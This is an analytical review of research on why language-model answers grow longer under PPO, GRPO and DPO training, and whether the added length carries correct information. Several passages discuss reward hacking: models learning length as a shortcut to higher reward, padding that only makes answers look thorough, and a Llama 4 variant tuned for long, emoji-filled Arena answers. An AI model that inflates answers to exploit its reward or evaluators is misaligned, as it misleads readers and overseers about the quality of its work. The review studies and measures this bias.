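With GAE, *R* enters the last token's advantage in full, the previous token's multiplied by λ, the one before that multiplied by λ², and so on. Over a long answer these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 when λ = 0.95. The total is therefore about 20*R* however long the answer is. Averaging over the *T* tokens of the answer, and changing the sign because training minimizes the loss, gives

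$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

up to a constant factor and a remainder that depends on how much the value network's predictions move before the last token.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than predicted, *R* = −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Better than predicted, *R* = 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The longer answer has the lower loss when the outcome is worse than predicted, and the shorter answer does when the outcome is better than predicted. With λ = 1, the average loss is about −*R* at any length, but errors in the value network's predictions then accumulate over the whole answer. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping λ below 1.

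To test the claim, they ran PPO on four olympiad problems that their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, never solved. Every answer earned the same reward of −0.5, so longer answers earned no more than shorter ones. The answers still got longer, and the loss fell as they did. The falling loss is weak evidence, because the formula implies that loss will fall whenever wrong answers get longer, whatever lengthens them. The growth in length is stronger evidence, since differences in reward can't explain it. But the test covered only one small model and four problems.

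The effect also depends on the value network making inaccurate predictions. If the network learned to predict −0.5 exactly, *R* would be zero and the formula would give no reason to expect longer answers. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the network doesn't quite learn this, because its predictions start near zero and a penalty on rapid change limits how fast they move.

The reversed sign implies that training on problems the model can sometimes solve should shorten its answers. The researchers trained on three sets of four problems, which the model initially solved between 16 and 38 percent of the time, and answers got shorter on all three as accuracy rose. They then trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on just eight problems. The smaller model's average answer across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0 to 58.4 percent.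 Its accuracy rose by 12.5 points on multiple-choice science questions but fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics tests. The larger model's results had the same pattern.

Fatemi and colleagues also point out that wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was correct and 11,519 when it was wrong. This gap is weak evidence that the loss lengthens answers, because hard problems lead to both errors and long attempts, and the researchers found a similar gap in models with and without reinforcement learning.

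### The dispute over the numerator

Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues overlook the numerator of the fraction. As an answer gets longer, the token count in the denominator grows, but so does the sum in the numerator. In the invented example, the long wrong answer has 1,000 tokens weighted −0.001 each, and the short one has 100 tokens weighted −0.01 each. The weights add up to −1 in both cases, so a longer wrong answer does not have a lower loss under GRPO.

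That is correct about the size of the loss, but a model learns from the gradient, the direction in which changing its parameters would reduce the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the textbook gradient for a whole answer is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of that sum. Dividing the loss by length has the same effect on this gradient as dividing the advantage by length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then counts as −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and as −0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, at least until clipping takes effect.

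The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, because the formula from Fatemi and colleagues also assumes that the code averages the loss over the answer's tokens. Dr. GRPO removes this division by length. Without it, *T* drops out and the total is about −*R*/(1 − λ) for both short and long answers. Longer answers therefore have an advantage in the formula only if λ is below 1 and the loss is divided by length.

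Fatemi and colleagues make a different argument about GRPO. Every answer ends with a special token that stops the text. In a wrong answer, this token has a negative advantage like all the others, so training makes the model less likely to stop at that point. In a correct answer, training makes it more likely to stop there. But their proof holds the rest of the answer fixed, while real training changes all the tokens at once.

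In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) say answers grow mainly because training gives every token in an answer equal credit, whether or not it contributed to the result, and then scales by length. Equal credit can't be the whole explanation, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and it produced shorter wrong answers than GRPO.

### How large the effect appears in 2026

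The division by length is now a well-known problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the resulting bias to particular choices about averaging, not to the use of rewards that a program can check. It adds that Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but makes updates noisier. Recent measurements of the effect on answer length range from slight to large.

*R²PO* (2026) reports one of the smaller estimates. On 100 primary-school maths problems, the original model's wrong answers averaged 281 tokens, already a third longer than its correct ones, which averaged 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average for wrong answers had risen 5 percent to 295 tokens, while the average for correct ones had not changed. But this was early in training, and the effect could grow over a longer run.

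*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports a much larger effect in one of its models. Dividing the loss by answer length on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model, made wrong answers much longer than correct ones, and training was unstable. Another training method that divides by answer length had the same problem. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answers to the same question vary in length, because the division matters more when lengths vary more. The standard deviation of length was 110 percent of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45 percent for the other model.

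The way answers are averaged is not the only part of the algorithm that affects length. In their early experiments, answers got shorter and scores fell when they made many small updates from each batch of answers, but answers got longer and scores held steady when they made one update per batch.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They find a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In their experiments, this removed more wrong answers than correct ones from the update, so the pressure towards short correct answers dominated. When they trained the same model on the same data, its answers got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, which is direct evidence that the loss can determine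 whether answers grow or shrink. But answers also grew with GSPO when they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, so the loss alone doesn't determine the direction.

Changing how the code averages tokens seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO's division by answer length with a popular alternative that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. They trained two models on two datasets each and tested them on mathematics and coding. Peak accuracy under the two rules differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by the group total had the higher peak in three of the four settings, but did better in only one at the end of training. It also has its own bias, giving wrong answers more weight in the update when they are longer than correct ones.

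Other runs show that growth is hard to attribute to one cause. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), wrong answers grew until most averages were between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, while correct ones stayed below about 4,000. But the reward in that run penalized length only in correct answers, so it did not discourage long wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, got shorter during training with checkable rewards. Their early answers were sometimes repetitive and used up the token limit before reaching a solution, so shorter answers may have been more likely to earn the reward.

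### Does this apply to training on preferences?

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics or code, where a program checks the result. Liu and colleagues found the division by length in general-purpose PPO code, so it may also have affected preference training, but they did not measure how much it lengthened answers there. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers also grew longer on legal and financial questions, where AI graders supplied the reward. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens in one domain and 2,400 in the other to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever grader the researchers used. They did not isolate the cause, and the graders may have preferred longer answers.

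Preference training also makes the sign of *R* hard to predict. A wrong answer in mathematics has a fixed low reward, but a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, since only the differences between them matter. The formula favours longer answers if most rewards fall below the value network's predictions, and shorter ones if most fall above. Singhal and colleagues' reward scaling, which subtracts the running average reward, might reduce this effect, and it did shorten the WebGPT answers. But scaling also changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so that result doesn't confirm the loss explanation.

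The KL penalty can push towards shorter answers. In preference training, PPO usually applies it to each token, so a longer answer has more chances to depart from the SFT model and can build up a larger total penalty. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, but Fatemi and colleagues kept it when they ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems. All the answers to a problem earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty was left in the loss. The model's answers soon fell below 80 tokens, probably because short answers had lower penalties.

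DPO offers another comparison because it doesn't use PPO's loss. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues applied it to a 2.8-billion-parameter model using two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. They were longer still when the researchers let the model move further from its starting point. So answers can grow without PPO's loss, and training can turn a small preference for length into a large increase.

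DPO's loss may also contribute to longer answers, however. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this loss is sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected version produced answers 10 to 40 percent shorter. The preference data therefore can't entirely explain why answers get longer under DPO.

If PPO's loss were the main cause of lengthening, PPO should lengthen answers more than DPO does. Singhal and colleagues found this on all three of their datasets. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, found the opposite when they trained ChatGLM, a mainly Chinese-language assistant. The table gives average lengths in tokens:

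| ChatGLM model | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 255 | 428 | 237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 306 | 411 | 380 |

Hou and colleagues report that DPO added about 110 tokens to the larger ChatGLM model's answers and PPO added about 75, though the lengths in their table give 105 and 74. They write that both methods lengthened answers in all their models, but PPO shortened the smaller model's answers by 18 tokens. GPT-4 scored the PPO answers slightly above the longer DPO answers at both model sizes.

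Hou and colleagues balanced their preference pairs by length, much as Singhal and colleagues did. During PPO, they also subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Either step could explain why PPO added less text than DPO. The DPO training also used their reward model, to choose its training pairs. The larger model's answers still grew by about a quarter under PPO. Some of that growth may have been useful, but human evaluators' preferences varied greatly by task. In creative writing, they preferred the PPO answer in 40 percent of comparisons and the SFT answer in 8 percent, and the rest were ties. In mathematics, they preferred the PPO answer in 16 percent and the SFT answer in 14 percent.

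## The view that longer answers carry information readers want

On the charitable view, people prefer a longer answer when the extra text is useful, for example when it covers something the short answer left out. If so, a reward model that learns this preference is working properly, and PPO lengthens answers because they were too short. A simple taste for length would not explain why the people who evaluated ChatGLM clearly favoured its PPO answers in creative writing but hardly at all in mathematics.

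### Length as completeness

Summaries of Reddit posts are a good test because raters can check them against the posts. Stiennon and colleagues treated length as part of the task, since how to balance coverage against conciseness is a matter of judgment. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Raters who chose a slightly longer summary because it captured more of the post were therefore following instructions.

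To estimate how much of the preference depended on length, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. Its inputs were the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(a_A - a_B + b \log \frac{\text{len}_A}{\text{len}_B}\right)$$

Here *a* is the estimated quality of each source, *b* is the effect of length, and σ turns the total into a probability. For summaries of equal length, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality remains. With this adjustment, the preference for the larger PPO model's summaries over human-written ones fell about 5 points, to about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of that model's improvement over the SFT model.

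Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The PPO models did better than the SFT models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger PPO model earned a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, against 20 percent for the SFT model and 23 percent for the human-written summaries. The benefit of length seemed to shrink as summaries grew. For news articles, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points in overall quality for the larger PPO model's summaries, which averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points for the published highlights, which averaged 314.

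Raters can favor coverage over accuracy, though. The researchers picked one comparison to illustrate this. One summary wrongly reported that the writer had doubts about trying on wedding dresses, while the other was accurate but missed most of the post. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate summary.

Short answers can leave out things that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports how models' answers change when a stored note says the user likes short answers. With the note, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer fell from 530 words to 152, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 96 to 89 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median fell from 478 words to 84, and its share from 88 to 70 percent. Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter. But DeepSeek cut more than two-thirds of its words and lost few critical items, so it didn't need most of its original length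 to cover them. Its share of optional items fell much more, from 61 to 37 percent, but it is harder to say whether readers want those.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot answers in late 2023. Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature measured. In written comments, at least 24 percent of participants asked for more detail at some point, and at least 7 percent asked for shorter answers. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, which is consistent with their comments. However, the median answer had only 57 words, and the balance of requests might be quite different for the much longer answers of current models.

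### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only a surface feature and that judges respond to the information that comes with it. They propose that an annotator *e* sees the quality of an answer *z* to an instruction *x* as the sum of two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

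*D* is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The win rate is the share of instructions on which one model's answer has a higher *Q* than the other's.

To measure information mass, Hu and colleagues use an entropy formula from the mathematician John von Neumann, following earlier work that applied it to the vectors with which a language model represents text:

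$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

Each λ<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variation among the vectors that lies in one direction, and the shares add up to 1. The entropy is 0 if all the variation lies in one direction, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread evenly over four. A text that covers many different things therefore scores higher than one that repeats the same point.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under various prompts and judged the results against its ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical and offensive answers lost by wide margins, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers pasted three times in a row gained length but no information, and they lost more often than they won.

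They then asked for concise or detailed answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise answers won 16 percent of comparisons with the ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 66 percent. The results were similar when a panel of 25 technology professionals and researchers judged the answers, at 11 and 62 percent.

Information and length increased together in the comparison between concise and detailed answers, so it doesn't separate their effects. Tripling an answer adds length without adding information, but the result is so odd that a judge could reject it as a malfunction. Reward models may also penalize repetition less than GPT-4 did. When Stiennon and colleagues gave their larger reward model the title of a post and the same title written twice, it scored the doubled version higher about 42 percent of the time.

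A more informative test had GPT-4 answer every instruction at five different lengths. The table shows how these answers did against its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

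The win rate fell for the longest answers, so the judge was not simply choosing the longer text. Information mass was still rising at that point, so it can't explain the fall either. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. The length the judge preferred also seems high for everyday instructions. When comparing answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred one of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

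### AdapAlpaca, a length-matched test

AlpacaEval compares each answer with a fixed reference, regardless of length. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of answers in the table as references and picks the one in the same length range as the answer being tested. It compares a 150-word answer with a reference of up to 200 words, and a 500-word answer with one of 400 to 600. This avoids the score adjustment that the length-controlled win rate makes afterwards.

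The human judges preferred GPT-4's detailed answers in 62 percent of comparisons with the fixed reference and 56 percent with a matched one. When the prompt asked for relevance and logic as well as detail, those figures were 67 and 59 percent. In both cases, about half of the lead over 50 percent remained when the reference was matched.

When the longer answers came from training, more of the gain in win rate remained after controlling for length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which lengthened its answers by roughly 80 words. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter version's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 4.7 and 3.2 points.

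AdapAlpaca matches lengths only coarsely, comparing answers of 210 and 390 words with the same reference. DPO could add 80 words to an answer without moving it into the next range, so some of the remaining gain may still come from length. Although their explanation of the win rate is favourable to longer answers, Hu and colleagues do not conclude that length deserves credit. They trace the judges' preference to annotators who favoured detailed answers and reward models that learned length as a shortcut, and they designed AdapAlpaca to remove the advantage of length.

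### The right length depends on the question

If people want detail on some questions and not on others, a reward model that ignores length will also make mistakes. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect readers to want a fuller answer when they ask for an explanation "like I'm five", and a direct one when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

Their reward model has three parts. One scores quality, one scores length, and a third reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

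$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\,R_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

On the WebGPT data, they compared it with an ordinary reward model and two that suppress length on every question. One of those two used Singhal and colleagues' balanced data. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score.

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Error rate, "length-sensitive" pairs | Error rate, "length-neutral" pairs |
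|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Question-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Suppressing length everywhere lowered accuracy by three or four points, while the question-dependent model raised it by one. Fein and colleagues found mistakes on verbose maths solutions that suggest a similar risk of overcorrection.

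But accuracy here means agreement with the raters. If the raters sometimes chose a longer answer for bad reasons, a reward model that stopped reproducing those choices would be better but score as less accurate. The split also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of pairs. An ordinary reward model that favors longer answers should be wrong about half the time on questions where length makes no difference, but it was wrong 64 percent of the time. Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the groups partly reflect which answer won.

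PPO with the ordinary reward model raised the average answer length from 198 to 261. With the question-dependent model, the average rose to 228, and GPT-4o judged that those answers won 37 percent of comparisons with the ordinary PPO answers and lost 28 percent. This supports the idea that some extra length is worth keeping. The ODIN results are harder to reconcile with the view that longer answers carry information readers want. ODIN's answers averaged 206, barely longer than before PPO, yet they won 28 percent of comparisons with the ordinary PPO answers and lost 31 percent. Most of the added length apparently made little difference to the judge.

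Real users' preferences also vary. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. For the average user, an answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) wins 60 percent of the time if the two answers match in accuracy, formatting and other measured features. On some kinds of prompt, it wins 66 percent of the time. They estimate that 9 percent of users prefer shorter answers.

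Accuracy mattered most overall, but mainly because users rejected very inaccurate answers. An answer that an AI judge scored 10 out of 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57 percent of the time. Being one standard deviation longer gave an answer a slightly larger advantage than that. The extra text may have contained useful detail that the accuracy score didn't measure, or it may only have made the answer look thorough.

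For some questions, readers probably want only a short answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, such as a question about the capital of Australia or a request for a one-line command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer and counted how many more characters a model used. The median excess differed by an order of magnitude across 76 models. A paragraph on the history of Canberra may be true and have high information mass, but still annoy someone who wanted one word. Because the benchmark includes only prompts of this kind, it can't show how common they are.

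A preference dataset can account for the useful detail in some longer answers. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators judge length against what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct. The guidelines also treat length as separate from merit, since an answer can be verbose because it is repetitive or because it is rich in detail.

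### Style as part of the answer

Training can also change how an answer presents the same facts. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert objects to the early dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that people have always valued style, and that a book which retells known material well can become a bestseller. On this view, style is closely tied to information, and a model that is more enjoyable to use is a better product even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

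Lambert compares Tülu 3's answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" after SFT and after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of prose. The DPO answer is about twice as long and has a numbered list and separate parts on applications and challenges. Lambert describes the information as similar, but only the longer answer makes the important point that the system infers a reward function from pairwise comparisons. Its formatting is less helpful than it looks, because the numbered list suggests a sequence of steps but mixes stages of the process with alternative techniques.

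Lambert's favourable example of PPO is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that started from another chat model and climbed 10 places on Arena after PPO. Its answers became longer in a way that Lambert believes helped the raters. The climb shows that people preferred the answers, but not that they did so because of the length, or that they learned more from them.

Lambert doesn't defend length for its own sake. The textbook warns that training for chattiness can damage a model's mathematics and coding, and credits Llama 3's popularity partly to answers that were more succinct than its rivals'. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course based on the book, calls length the easiest surface feature to over-optimize and gives Llama 4 as an example. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. That version ranked second, while the model Meta later released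 placed far down the leaderboard.

Lambert acknowledges that longer answers can also feel more thorough to people who read them quickly. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, participants often scanned the longer answers for relevant parts but said they valued them for being more comprehensive. Six participants still preferred the assistant that gave shorter answers, while three preferred the one that gave longer answers.

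### What the view predicts about correct claims

False statements add to information mass, as true ones do. Correcting Jupiter's orbit from 29 years to 12 in the earlier example would hardly change it. Hu and colleagues treat correctness as part of desirability, but they define desirability by whether the annotator accepts the answer. An error the annotator misses therefore needn't lower either part of the score. They tested answers with obvious faults, but not fluent answers with a few wrong facts.

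Counting correct claims is a better test. If PPO adds information that readers want, the number of distinct correct claims per answer should rise, and rise more on questions that call for detail than on those that call for a single fact. The share of claims that are correct could stay the same or fall a little, because a longer answer has more opportunities for error.

Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct, and a long one makes 20, 17 of them correct. Accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, but the reader gets 8 more correct claims and 2 more false ones. If all the correct claims are equally useful, the long answer is better as long as a false claim does less harm than four correct ones do good. That condition may hold for holiday suggestions but probably doesn't for drug doses.

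If answers grew longer but did not contain more correct claims, that would be strong evidence against the view that the extra length carries information readers want. An increase in correct claims would not prove the view, because true statements may also be the easiest text for a model to add when it is exploiting a reward for length. The added claims would also have to be useful to the person asking.

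## Do longer answers contain more that is correct?

Longer answers usually contain more correct claims than shorter ones, but also more false ones. Whether the extra correct claims are worth the extra false ones seems to depend largely on how much the model knows about the subject. The measured result also depends on what researchers count.

### Ways to measure correctness

The method that takes the least work compares only the final answer with an answer key, so it would miss the wrong explanation in the PPO model's answer about the magnet.

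For answers of several paragraphs, researchers check the claims one by one. The best-known procedure comes from *FActScore* (2023). A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and then checks each of them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score for an answer *y* is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

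and a model's FActScore is the average over all the questions it answers. This is precision, the share of claims that are correct. It isn't recall, the share of the relevant information that an answer covers, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, the method also gives every fact the same weight. A wrong birthplace costs as much as a wrong drug dose.

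LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, uses a measure called F1@K that also rewards detail. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so the measure sets a target of *K* correct claims instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formulas, with *S* for the number of supported claims and *N* for the number of unsupported ones:

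$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

*P* is precision, and *R<sub>K</sub>* takes the place of recall. An answer needs both to score well. The table applies the formulas to the invented short and long answers from the end of the last section:

| Answer | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
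| Short | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Long | 17 | 3 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The long answer scores higher if *K* is 10 or 20 and lower if *K* is 5, so choosing *K* means deciding how much detail readers want.

According to *HalluLens* (2025), LongFact bases recall on the lengths that people prefer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the comparison, at 92.8 percent, but scored only 73.5 with *K* at 64. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets *K* at the median number of claims in all the models' answers on a topic area. If every model began to write longer answers, *K* would rise, and the same short answer would score lower.

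*Beyond Precision* (2026) comes closer to measuring true recall. Its method retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of reference facts from them, and measures how much of that list the answer covers, giving more weight to important facts.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared them with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the majority on 70 percent of the claims, and SAFE, the checker that comes with LongFact and searches Google, matched it on 84 percent. FActScore's main weakness was its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a true claim about who directed a film because the page on one of the actors didn't mention the director. Long answers tend to add side details like this, so FActScore may well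 overcount their errors.

YapBench, a benchmark of short-answer prompts by Borisov and colleagues, measures how many characters a response uses beyond a minimal sufficient answer. It counts this extra text whether or not the text is true.

### Accuracy after preference training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured answer length and counted correct and false claims before and after preference training. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained it with DPO instead of PPO, using the SFT model to rate the answers in the preference pairs. Arrows in the table run from the SFT model's average to the DPO model's. The tests were 183 biographies, 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval, and 141 questions from FAVA, a benchmark for factual errors.

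| Test | Length | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,221 → 1,494 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 |
| AlpacaEval, factual | 969 → 1,586 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 |
| FAVA | 912 → 1,540 | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |

Correct claims increased on all three tests, as the charitable view predicts. False claims also increased, but by very different amounts across tests. DPO added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per answer on biographies, compared with 6.9 correct claims and only one false claim on FAVA.

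The FActScore on FAVA still fell. It averages the percentage of correct claims in each answer, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. If all the claims are pooled instead, the correct share rises from 45 to 51 percent. Whether DPO made the model more accurate on FAVA therefore depends on how one takes the average.

Much of the extra text apparently contained no new claims that a checker could extract. Answers grew 64 percent longer on the AlpacaEval questions and 69 percent longer on the FAVA questions, but the number of claims grew by only 26 and 17 percent. The rest of the added text could be helpful explanation or filler, and counting claims can't distinguish the two.

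On biographies, supervised fine-tuning added more false claims than DPO did afterwards. The pretrained model averaged 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 false ones when its prompt included five examples, and supervised fine-tuning raised these averages to 21.1 and 26.8. Lin and colleagues also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with PPO. Its biographies averaged 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 false ones, the lowest correct share of any 70-billion-parameter model in the study. But Meta used its own fine-tuning data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PPO.

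Lin and colleagues then added preference pairs in which the better answer was the more accurate one. On the AlpacaEval questions, the new model averaged 23.1 correct claims and 28.7 false ones, and its answers were only 4 percent shorter than those of the ordinary DPO model. It kept the extra correct claims without the extra false ones, which is good evidence that the false claims came from what the training rewarded and were not an unavoidable result of length.

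Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran PPO itself. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, with 13 billion parameters, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The scores below are for their best preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with a reward model of the same size as the policy:

| Category | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 52.0 |
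| Coding | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 54.4 |

Ivison and colleagues found that factuality hardly changed after PPO, and that it fell slightly with each of the four other datasets they tried. They conclude that preference training improves chat abilities and style but is less effective at teaching a model new facts. That seems right, since a score for a whole answer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. But they measured factuality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so their results don't show whether PPO added errors to free-form answers.

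The large gain in truthfulness is harder to interpret. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an answer counts only if automatic classifiers label it both truthful and informative. A model can therefore raise its score by giving informative answers where it used to be evasive. The gain also depended heavily on the data. PPO on Stack Exchange votes lowered the score from 56.6 to 54.2, and PPO on Arena votes lowered it to 55.8. Ivison and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so readers can't tell whether the models that gained most in truthfulness also wrote the longest answers.

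In one experiment, PPO continued for three passes over the prompts instead of one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, even though it is corrected for length. But accuracy on GSM8K peaked after the first pass and then fell, and the ability to follow instructions that a program can check peaked after about half a pass.

More recent studies mostly test other methods, and their results are mixed. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO often raised the rate of false content on AlpacaEval, for instance from 11 to 15 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), all four reasoning models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning became more accurate on two sets of short factual questions. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues,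 2025) found more errors in reasoning models' long answers. Across six tests, DeepSeek-R1's rate of false claims was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's.

The last two results are compatible. A reasoning model may recall a single fact better, because it can reconsider before answering, and still make more mistakes when it has to write several paragraphs. Neither study isolates the effect of preference training, since reinforcement learning for reasoning models mainly targets mathematics and code.

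### Why added claims are often wrong

Comparing two models does not show whether length itself causes errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions and changed only the requested length. When the requested length of biographies rose from about 100 to 500 words, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5 to 90.5 percent. For descriptions of things such as viruses, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

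If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, this drop means that a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct claims as a 100-word one and more than eight times as many false ones. About 90 percent of the added claims would then be correct. In Lin and colleagues' study, which used the same 183 names, correct claims made up only about 30 percent of the net increase in claims from DPO. The two studies used different checkers, which probably explains part of the gap, but GPT-4o also had far more factual knowledge than Llama 2.

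Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline. The first was that one error leads to others. They put a mistake, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, into the opening sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. The later sentences were 91.2 percent correct, compared with 90.8 percent after a correct opening. The second was that models lose accuracy after writing a lot of text, but new passages were equally accurate however much text came before them. The results supported the third reason, staying on one topic. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about a single topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it uses its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable details later.

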